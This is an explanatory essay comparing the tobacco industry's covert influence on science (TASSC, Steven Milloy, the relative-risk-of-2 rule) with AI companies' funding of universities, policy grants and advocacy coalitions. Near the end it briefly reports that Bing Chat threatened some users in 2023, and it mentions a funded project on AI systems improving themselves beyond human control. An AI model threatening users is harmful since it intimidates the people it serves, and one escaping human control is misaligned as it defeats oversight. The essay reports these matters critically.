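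Garrey Carruthers, a former governor of New Mexico, was the spokesman on the tour. The budget allowed $5,000 a month for him, and APCO managed his schedule and briefed him. When a Denver radio station asked who was financing TASSC, he answered, "We don't want to be caught being a crusader for a single industry." Philip Morris had drafted replies to awkward questions. It would admit to being a sponsor but not say how much it paid. The scripted reply was "No, not at all" if a reporter asked whether the company had created TASSC as a front group.

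A June 1993 list of TASSC's supporters includes a lumber company, several metalworking firms, a recording studio in Las Cruces and academics at Columbia and the University of Pittsburgh. Many of them had no obvious stake in tobacco and may well not have known who was behind the group. Executives from Exxon, General Motors and Dow Chemical later supported it, and some accounts list their companies as funders. Other companies probably gave much less than Philip Morris, which budgeted $880,000 for the group in 1994. A seat on TASSC's steering committee cost $10,000 in 1995.

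Some of TASSC's complaints about other regulations may have been right. Its advisers included Bruce Ames, a distinguished biochemist who had long argued that people worried too much about traces of pesticide, a view he held independently of any payment. TASSC misled people about who had assembled these advisers and why.

TobaccoTactics' *APCO Associates* dates the start of TASSC to 1994, but the name appears in an APCO memo from May 1993, and Carruthers began his tour that December.

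### Steven Milloy

Steven Milloy became executive director of TASSC in March 1997, after APCO had given it up as a client. The *New York Times* had reported a speech in which an APCO vice-president talked freely about how he set up such groups, and the EOP Group, a lobbying firm with chemical, pesticide and oil clients, took over TASSC soon afterwards. Milloy was one of EOP's lobbyists. Accounts of TASSC often wrongly put him at its head from the start. SFOF Exposed, a campaign site critical of him, has him running it in the early 1990s.

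Milloy had worked on secondhand smoke before he joined TASSC. In 1992 he was at Multinational Business Services, the firm of James Tozzi, a former White House budget official. Philip Morris called Tozzi its "primary contact" on the EPA assessment. Milloy then wrote reports arguing that most environmental risks were too small for anyone to prove they existed, and started a website, the Junk Science Home Page, where he called himself "the Junkman". He dismissed the EPA report as "a joke". The press release announcing his appointment at TASSC mentioned his six years of work on environmental policy but not the tobacco connection.

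Philip Morris allotted TASSC $200,000 in its 1997 budget, and that September Milloy asked Brown & Williamson for another $50,000, according to Media Matters. Philip Morris retired the coalition in 1998, and Milloy then ran a similarly named organisation from his home. DeSmog's *Steven J. Milloy* reports that he remained a Philip Morris consultant through 2005 and charged the company $92,500 in fees and expenses in both 2000 and 2001.

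By then he was also a columnist for Fox News. The New Republic's *Smoked Out* revealed in 2006 that he had taken money from industries with a stake in his columns. According to SourceWatch's *Steven J. Milloy*, Fox News said that it had not known about his connection to Philip Morris and that he should have disclosed it. He seems to have answered that his funding was not "relevant" to what he wrote, according to Discover's *Junk Science Writing*. Few newspaper readers can check a claim about epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, so they have to rely partly on the columnist's independence. His answer would be more reasonable for an argument that readers can check themselves.

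Milloy has stayed active in environmental politics. SFOF Exposed lists him as an adjunct fellow at the National Center for Public Policy Research and a member of an energy task force at the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that drafts model laws for state legislators.

### Disregarding relative risks below 2

TASSC attacked the EPA's report after it came out. Philip Morris also wanted rules that would stop governments from acting on such evidence. In 2001, Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) described this effort using the company's internal documents. UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* summarises their findings.

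The Chemical Manufacturers Association drafted standards called "Good Epidemiology Practices". Philip Morris modified them and promoted them at seminars in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China between 1994 and 2000. The seminars looked independent and covered other industries' concerns, but documents connect Philip Morris to all of them. Much of the content was unobjectionable advice about doing careful research, but Philip Morris's version would also have had officials disregard any relative risk below 2.

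Relative risk is the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. Secondhand smoke has a relative risk of about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease, so the rule would have excluded almost all of the evidence that secondhand smoke is harmful.

A relative risk of 1.2 adds little to one person's risk of dying from an uncommon disease, but it can mean many deaths across a large population. If a disease kills ten in every 100,000 unexposed people each year, a relative risk of 1.2 means it will kill twelve in every 100,000 exposed people. Among 50 million exposed people, those two extra deaths per 100,000 add up to 1,000 a year. The number of extra deaths rises with both the relative risk and the rate of the disease among unexposed people. If that rate were 100 per 100,000 and the relative risk 1.3, the same 50 million people would suffer 15,000 extra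 deaths a year.

A second calculation gives the share of exposed people's cases that the exposure caused. If RR is the relative risk, that share is (RR − 1)/RR.

| Relative risk | Deaths per 100,000 exposed, if the unexposed rate is 10 | Share of those deaths due to exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 | 17% |
| 1.3 | 13 | 23% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% |
| 20 | 200 | 95% |

The threshold of 2 comes from the third row. In a civil lawsuit, a plaintiff usually has to show that the exposure more likely than not caused the illness. At a relative risk of 2, the chance that it did is 50%, so a court deciding about one sick waiter has some reason to ask for a figure above 2. Even in such a case the rule is rough, because the formula counts only extra cases, not people who would have fallen ill anyway but did so sooner because of the exposure.

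A regulator needs to know how many people a smoking ban would save, but not which ones. At a relative risk of 1.2, other people's smoke causes two of every twelve deaths from the disease among those exposed. A ban would have prevented those two deaths, even though nobody can tell which two they were.

A better argument for being wary of small relative risks is that modest errors in a study, such as the misclassification that the industry alleged in Hirayama's, can produce them. Epidemiologists take this seriously, but an error that could explain a result may not be the actual cause. To find out, researchers can estimate how large the error is likely to be, look for higher risks at higher exposures, and compare the result with what they know from studies of animals and smokers. Under a fixed cutoff, officials would have had to ignore the result before anybody did that work.

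British American Tobacco also saw the value of such rules. In a panel in Bero's chapter, Katherine Smith, Anna Gilmore and Gary Fooks quote the company's 1995 prediction that legally required "structured risk assessment" would "remove the possibility" of public smoking restrictions based on claims about risk. The company worked through a Brussels think tank, the European Policy Centre, and recruited oil, chemical and drug companies to help. When the EU's members amended their treaty in 1997 to make the European Commission consult widely and minimise burdens on business, the company privately called it "an important victory". That may have been wishful, since the treaty's wording was vague and included no threshold for relative risk. The EU had passed no resolution on Good Epidemiology Practices by late 2000, according to Ong and Glantz, and smoking bans later spread across Europe.

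Philip Morris had more success in Washington. In 1998 Congress gave the public access to data from federally funded research, and two years later it passed the Data Quality Act, which made agencies set standards for the information they publish. Bero cites internal documents in which the industry planned how to promote such laws while hiding its own role. Sharing data is generally good for science, and Yano used the original data to expose the industry's misleading analysis of its Japanese study. But the access rules covered only government-funded data, so they would not have opened up that study.

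In *The Science for Profit Model*, Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021) reviewed 68 publications on how companies influence science. Changing the criteria for proof was among the tactics they found across eight industries. These publications set out to study corporate influence, so the review is weak evidence of how common the tactic is among companies in general.

### The critics' case

Some of the objections to the EPA's report were reasonable. The best known was about its confidence interval, the range of values that fits the data at a chosen level of confidence. Researchers usually use a 95% interval and call an increase in risk statistically significant if the whole interval lies above a relative risk of 1. The EPA used a 90% interval, which is narrower and so makes significance easier to reach.

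SourceWatch's *Risk Assessment* gives the usual defence of the 90% interval, which is that it is roughly equivalent to testing only for harm. The stricter test also allows for the possibility that breathing smoke protects people from lung cancer, which hardly anyone believed. This is a good answer, but an agency publishing such a contested report would have been wiser to avoid appearing to relax the usual standard.

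*Smoke and Mirrors*, a 1993 magazine article by Gary Huber and two colleagues that the Cato Institute published, went much further and accused the EPA of manipulating data and ignoring chemical evidence. Huber was a tobacco industry consultant. In May 1993 he received a recruitment packet from TASSC and forwarded it to one of the industry's lawyers. The Cato Institute also printed a letter defending the EPA. The letter pointed out that the agency had based its conclusion on all of the evidence together, and that the conclusion did not depend on the confidence interval from its pooled analysis.

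Tobacco companies and growers sued, and in July 1998 federal district judge William Osteen ruled against the report. Bero describes the defeat as procedural, but Osteen also criticised how the EPA had selected and analysed its evidence. In 2002 an appeals court threw out his ruling because courts had no jurisdiction to review a report of this kind, without deciding whether he had been right about the science. The industry never overturned the EPA's classification, but for four years it could cite Osteen's ruling to dispute the classification.

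Other critics complained about how anti-smoking campaigners treated scientists who disagreed with them. In 2003 James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat published a large study in the *BMJ*, partly funded by the tobacco industry, that found no significant link between a spouse's smoking and deaths from lung cancer or heart disease. Enstrom argued in *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research* (2007) that his opponents had attacked him personally instead of answering his results.

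Phillips (2007), in *Warning*, supported him and added his own story. Phillips studied smokeless tobacco as a substitute for cigarettes at the University of Alberta, partly with unrestricted money from the smokeless tobacco industry. His faculty colleagues voted to forbid him from taking the grants, and the dean told him his job would end, before the university's administration upheld his right to the funding. He also noted that Michael Siegel, an anti-smoking researcher with no industry money, had met similar hostility for pointing out exaggerated claims. Phillips singled out the claim that secondhand smoke in public places causes 40% or even 60% of all heart attacks. That is impossible with a relative risk of around 1.3, because secondhand smoke could account for only 23% of heart disease even if everybody were exposed.

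Phillips had a point about exaggeration, and if his account is accurate, his colleagues treated him badly. But he was wrong to suggest that the industry no longer posed much of a threat to honest science. His reason was that people had learned to discount its claims and watch it closely, but they had learned to do that largely because courts had forced it to release its documents. He also thought that the evidence and people's dislike of breathing smoke were "quite sufficient" to justify banning smoking indoors in public places, the policy that Philip Morris had spent so much to prevent.

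### What later evidence showed

Later research mostly supported the EPA. The European study that Philip Morris had hoped to undermine came out in 1998. Besides the 16% higher lung cancer risk among smokers' spouses, it found a 17% higher risk among non-smokers exposed at work. Neither figure was statistically significant by itself, which is common with effects this small. California's environmental agency reviewed the subject in 1997, when it answered the industry's criticisms of the EPA, and again in 2005. It concluded that secondhand smoke also causes heart disease, asthma in children and sudden infant death. Legg and colleagues cite newer evidence that health improves after governments restrict smoking.

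The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the risk is large enough to matter. *Much of what we've been told about secondhand smoke is wrong* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2024), by a co-author of the 2003 *BMJ* paper, calls the risk "negligible" and cites a recent estimate that secondhand smoke accounts for 0.7% of cancer deaths, compared with 28.5% for smoking. About 600,000 Americans die of cancer each year, so 0.7% is roughly 4,000 deaths, more than the EPA estimated in 1993.

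## What has been compared in AI companies' funding of universities and policy research

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Its title adapts the name Project Whitecoat, replacing the laboratory coat with the programmer's sweatshirt. Mohamed Abdalla was then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Toronto, and his brother Moustafa was a graduate student at Harvard Medical School.

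Abdalla and Abdalla identified four aims in the literature on tobacco funding. Cigarette makers gave money to universities to look socially responsible, to influence the universities' events and decisions, to steer the questions scientists asked, and to find sympathetic academics they could use. The brothers then looked for technology companies whose activities would serve the same aims.

Some of the examples closely match the tobacco industry's conduct. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, cited a paper when writing to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it, much as the Tobacco Institute used to cite CTR's grantees. Other examples are looser, such as the finding that almost every ethics workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had an organiser with a current or recent tie to a big technology company from 2015 to 2019. The one exception was about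 banking and featured four heads of AI at big banks. Technology companies employ so many AI researchers that these ties would probably have arisen without anybody planning them.

### The faculty survey

Abdalla and Abdalla also examined the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They recorded whether each had ever won a grant or award from any of fourteen companies they classed as Big Tech. Among professors whose funding they could establish, 58% of those who had published on AI ethics had taken such money, compared with 52% overall.

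| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| Published on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |

The six-point gap is little evidence about ethics research, because the share is also 58% among professors working on AI of any kind. The last column gives the lowest and highest possible shares, depending on whether none or all of the professors with unknown funding had taken company money, and these ranges overlap almost completely.

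A wider count includes student fellowships, internships, consulting and past jobs. On that measure, 32 of the 33 ethics authors with known histories (97%) had a financial tie to a big technology company at some point, compared with 84% of all professors. This is good evidence that the field and the companies are closely connected, but an internship ten years ago gives a researcher much less reason for bias than a grant up for renewal.

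Abdalla and Abdalla only counted the professors' ties, so their survey also has no information about what the professors concluded. Barnes and Bero, by contrast, had compared the conclusions of reviews on passive smoking.

"The Grey Hoodie Project" acknowledges most of the limits of its comparison between technology and tobacco companies. It does not claim that technology companies set out to influence academia, because it could not prove this. No lawsuit had produced documents about their funding like those from the tobacco cases. The paper also acknowledges that four elite universities do not represent all of academia, that most people think technology has done more good than harm, and that the harm from an algorithm is harder to identify than a death from smoking. Researchers often cannot study a company's systems without its cooperation, so some have to accept a conflict of interest to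 do critical work.

They chose tobacco partly for rhetorical reasons. Early readers could not see how funding might sway research, so the brothers used people's "negative gut reaction" to cigarette makers to have the idea taken seriously. This probably also put some readers off. Williams (2021), in *The paper has been very divisive*, reported that academics at another conference had rejected the paper as "conspiratorial". The criticism was unfair, because the brothers argue that money can bend research even if nobody intends it to. But Project Whitecoat was a covert scheme, and naming the paper after it leads readers to expect another one.

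A few internal documents have leaked. Williams describes one from October 2020 that showed Google planning to use "academic allies" against European competition rules. This is evidence of intent, but only for a single campaign. More documents may come out in court. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general brought against OpenAI in October 2026, with many claims similar to those that Meta had recently settled. Such suits can force companies to hand over internal papers, though these suits may never touch on research grants.

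### Larger measurements

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) studied 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, with data up to 2022. The share of papers acknowledging industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are a minimum, since authors sometimes forget to acknowledge funding and the count leaves out other help, such as free computing power. Public and non-profit funders still supported about half of all papers from 2018 to 2022.

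Industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding, but the threshold was 570 citations for the first group and 893 for the second. The thresholds differ because each group's was set by a version of the h-index, the largest number *h* for which *h* papers in the group have at least *h* citations each.

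Industry-funded research has also been called insular because it cites other industry-funded papers more than average. The difference is small, about two percentage points, and it was larger for publicly funded papers and unfunded papers, each citing others in their own category.

The study shows that company money supports a disproportionate share of the work that others build on. This could shape which questions researchers study, even if it changed no results. These findings are not evidence of bias. Companies release widely used tools, such as Meta's PyTorch software, and the papers describing them collect many citations. Companies may also pick good researchers.

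Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked at influence on regulation more broadly. They drew up a list of 27 ways in which companies can influence rules and public debate, including lobbying, paying for research and hiring former officials. They then marked up 100 news articles and found 249 instances. A press summary, the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, presented this as showing that AI companies use techniques similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. (Trinity College Dublin led the study, although some of its authors worked elsewhere, including Edinburgh.)

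The similarity partly results from the method, because Birhane and colleagues based their list on earlier research into those same industries. The labels also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article independently, and they chose exactly the same labels for only 21 of the 100 articles and had no label in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, which doesn't show that another pair of readers would choose the same labels.

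The choice of articles also affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 sampled from the news agency Reuters. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. An official can use their list to know what to look for, but not to determine whether a company that complains about "red tape" is wrong.

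### Small grants for safety research

In December 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offered up to $2 million for outside research on AI safety and well-being. A week earlier, its lawyers had argued that the company was not to blame for a California teenager's suicide. In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025) accused OpenAI of spending a pittance on research that could not succeed.

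Matias and Epps mainly complained that OpenAI's grants for work on AI and mental health were too small and that the company was not offering what researchers needed most, data on how people use its products. The grants ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, while the median research project grant from the US government's mental health institute was $642,918 in 2024.

Suppose that 1% of people have a mental health crisis in a given year, and that heavy chatbot use raises this to 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 7,700 heavy users and 7,700 other people. A $100,000 grant would leave about $6.50 for each of them. Yet an effect of that size would mean a great many crises among hundreds of millions of users. Company records could make such a study much cheaper, at least for measuring how much people used the product.

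Small studies of a modest effect often miss it, which would help the propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' simulation. Matias and Epps add that a scientist who takes company money loses credibility. In their own research, grieving families had refused to talk to any scientist funded by the companies they blamed.

The charge is overstated in places. Underfunded studies don't "inevitably" produce inconclusive results, since a small grant can pay for useful work, such as interviews with patients or a questionnaire that larger studies later adopt. Matias and Epps also claim that grantwashing "works every time", which a short opinion article could hardly establish. They do not claim to know OpenAI's motives. Their evidence about motive concerns Meta, which gave six scientists $50,000 grants to study Instagram in 2019. According to a court ruling they quote, Meta's leaders were pressing the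 company's own researchers to "amend their research to limit Meta's potential liability".

The word "playbook" overstates the similarity to the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR). CTR gave scientists substantial sums, mostly to study questions that could not embarrass the tobacco companies that sponsored it. Critics of OpenAI make nearly the opposite complaint, that it offered too little money for research on the right questions.

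OpenAI made a different kind of commitment in November 2026, when *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* announced $2 million for an outside scientific network that will develop tools for measuring AI's risks and benefits for children. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*, the research teams will control their own conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings. These terms protect the researchers, although CTR's grantees could publish freely too. The terms do not by themselves give researchers the usage data that Matias and Epps wanted.

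They proposed that AI companies spend 3–5% of their research budgets on independent safety science. They took the figure from the Human Genome Project, which set aside that share for research on the ethical, legal and social questions raised by genetics.

### Grants for policy research

OpenAI has also begun paying policy organisations to study what governments should do about AI. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (August 2026) names 14 projects, chosen from more than 400 applicants, that will share $1 million and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. The projects run for six months and will report in 2027. OpenAI had published its own policy proposals in April, and it asked the grantees to test and challenge its assumptions.

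Secrecy defined Project Whitecoat, whereas OpenAI named the recipients and described their projects before they had produced anything, so a legislator who reads one of the reports can find out who paid for it. Many of the recipients were also well established before OpenAI existed, including the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to prevent nuclear and biological catastrophes.

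A company can fund research selectively without doing so in secret, though. Several of the subjects suit OpenAI. One project will help US states expand electricity supply to meet demand from data centres, and two will examine a "Right to AI", which would presumably mean more people using products like OpenAI's. None of the 14 descriptions mentions companies' legal liability for harm, although families and state governments are suing OpenAI over it.

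Other projects are less convenient for OpenAI. The Tax Foundation will study how to raise revenue if AI shifts income from workers to companies. The Institute for Security and Technology will work out how to recognise and respond to AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control, which is among the most serious dangers attributed to OpenAI's own research. OpenAI's list has gaps, but it includes the danger of AI, whereas CTR's early list of research areas left out smoking.

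A fairer test will be what happens when a grantee disagrees with OpenAI. The announcement includes no terms on who controls publication and no explanation of how OpenAI chose 14 proposals from 400. The cash grants average about $71,000, so most of these organisations could probably risk offending OpenAI, but they might still hope for a second grant.

### A coalition that hid its sponsor

The closest parallel to TASSC is the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, which has nothing to do with research. It is a political action committee, a body that raises and spends money on campaigns, and OpenAI is its only funder. It campaigned in California for rules that would make AI companies check users' ages and protect children.

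OpenAI's support for the policy itself was public. Common Sense Media (2026), a child advocacy group, announced on 9 January that it and OpenAI had merged their competing ballot measures into one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote it, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*. The two organisations later put the measure on hold to negotiate with the state legislature, and the coalition began asking children's groups to endorse its priorities.

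Those requests caused trouble because several groups had not known of OpenAI's role, according to the San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet. Mysterium VPN, a software company whose blog retells the report, adds that the coalition's homepage did not mention OpenAI. A February flyer had named OpenAI in fine print, but the March emails did not. At least two groups withdrew when they found out. Futurism's *Open Secrets* called the coalition a front group.

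The term fits the March emails fairly well, because they presented a children's coalition to people who would have wanted to know that an AI company was paying for it. But Philip Morris had scripted a flat denial for reporters who asked whether it had created TASSC, and nothing similar has emerged about OpenAI. Anyone who had read the January announcement would also have known that OpenAI backed the policy.

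It is harder to say whether the policy served children or the company. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill in 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined other critics in asking OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. Common Sense Media, which wrote the combined measure, called it the strongest of its kind in the country. Parents can judge that dispute from the text of the measure, but the groups that the coalition approached could not judge the coalition in the same way because they did not know who was behind it.

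### How much evidence to demand

Philip Morris wanted officials to disregard any relative risk below 2. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell see a similar danger in calls for "evidence-based AI policy". Their paper *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a very high standard of proof can stop governments from collecting the evidence they need to meet it.

One paper prints three unattributed calls for caution and asks the reader to guess the source of each. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed an AI safety bill in California. The three sound alike, but whether a request for more evidence is reasonable depends on how much evidence already exists. By 1965 the Surgeon General had reported that smoking causes lung cancer,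 while the members of Congress were writing about mass-casualty harms that had not happened.

S. J. Green, a former research head at British American Tobacco, eventually turned against the industry's approach. Casper and colleagues quote his view that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, but Green had seen the industry use this method while he worked there.

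Casper and colleagues' more useful contribution is to distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what a company may do with its AI systems. Process rules govern how it works, for example by making it register large models, assess their risks or report serious incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule. It is a poor reason to postpone a process rule, because that rule would produce the missing evidence at fairly low cost.

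The main academic statement that Casper and colleagues criticise is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers published in 2024. Bommasani and his co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues found the paper's four proposed milestones too vague to guide anyone. They also found that five of the seventeen authors had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. One was a vice-president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI firms. Bommasani and his co-authors later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies.

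This was a serious lapse, but it doesn't make the seventeen wrong. Their position is closer to their critics' than the quarrel suggests. A process rule is hardly a "highly committal" policy. All seventeen have since called on governments to require AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices and to protect outside researchers who test AI systems, and this time they disclosed several company ties. They also acknowledged that the tobacco industry had exploited uncertainty to delay regulation.

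The remaining disagreement is about substantive rules for dangers that nobody has yet observed. The history of tobacco is little help there, because cigarette makers were disputing a harm that researchers had already studied and that had killed large numbers of people. With a new AI system, the relevant studies may not exist until after people have started using it.

### Publishing unfavourable results

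Philip Morris held back unwelcome results from its German laboratory, but AI companies sometimes publish research that reflects badly on their own products. In January 2026 Anthropic, which sells its AI model Claude to programmers among others, released *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised trial in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and did not finish significantly faster.

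Anthropic published this unfavourable finding itself, which a company that wanted only to reassure its customers would not have done. CTR's unfavourable findings, by contrast, came from university scientists.

Other companies have been less forthcoming. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Casper and colleagues point out that the company never published a report explaining why. Documents leaked in 2020 showed Google encouraging its researchers to "strike a positive tone" when they wrote about its technology. Even a company that publishes some bad news may be withholding worse news, and outsiders cannot tell how many studies it has run. Medical researchers deal with this problem by registering trials before they begin, so anyone can see which results were never published.
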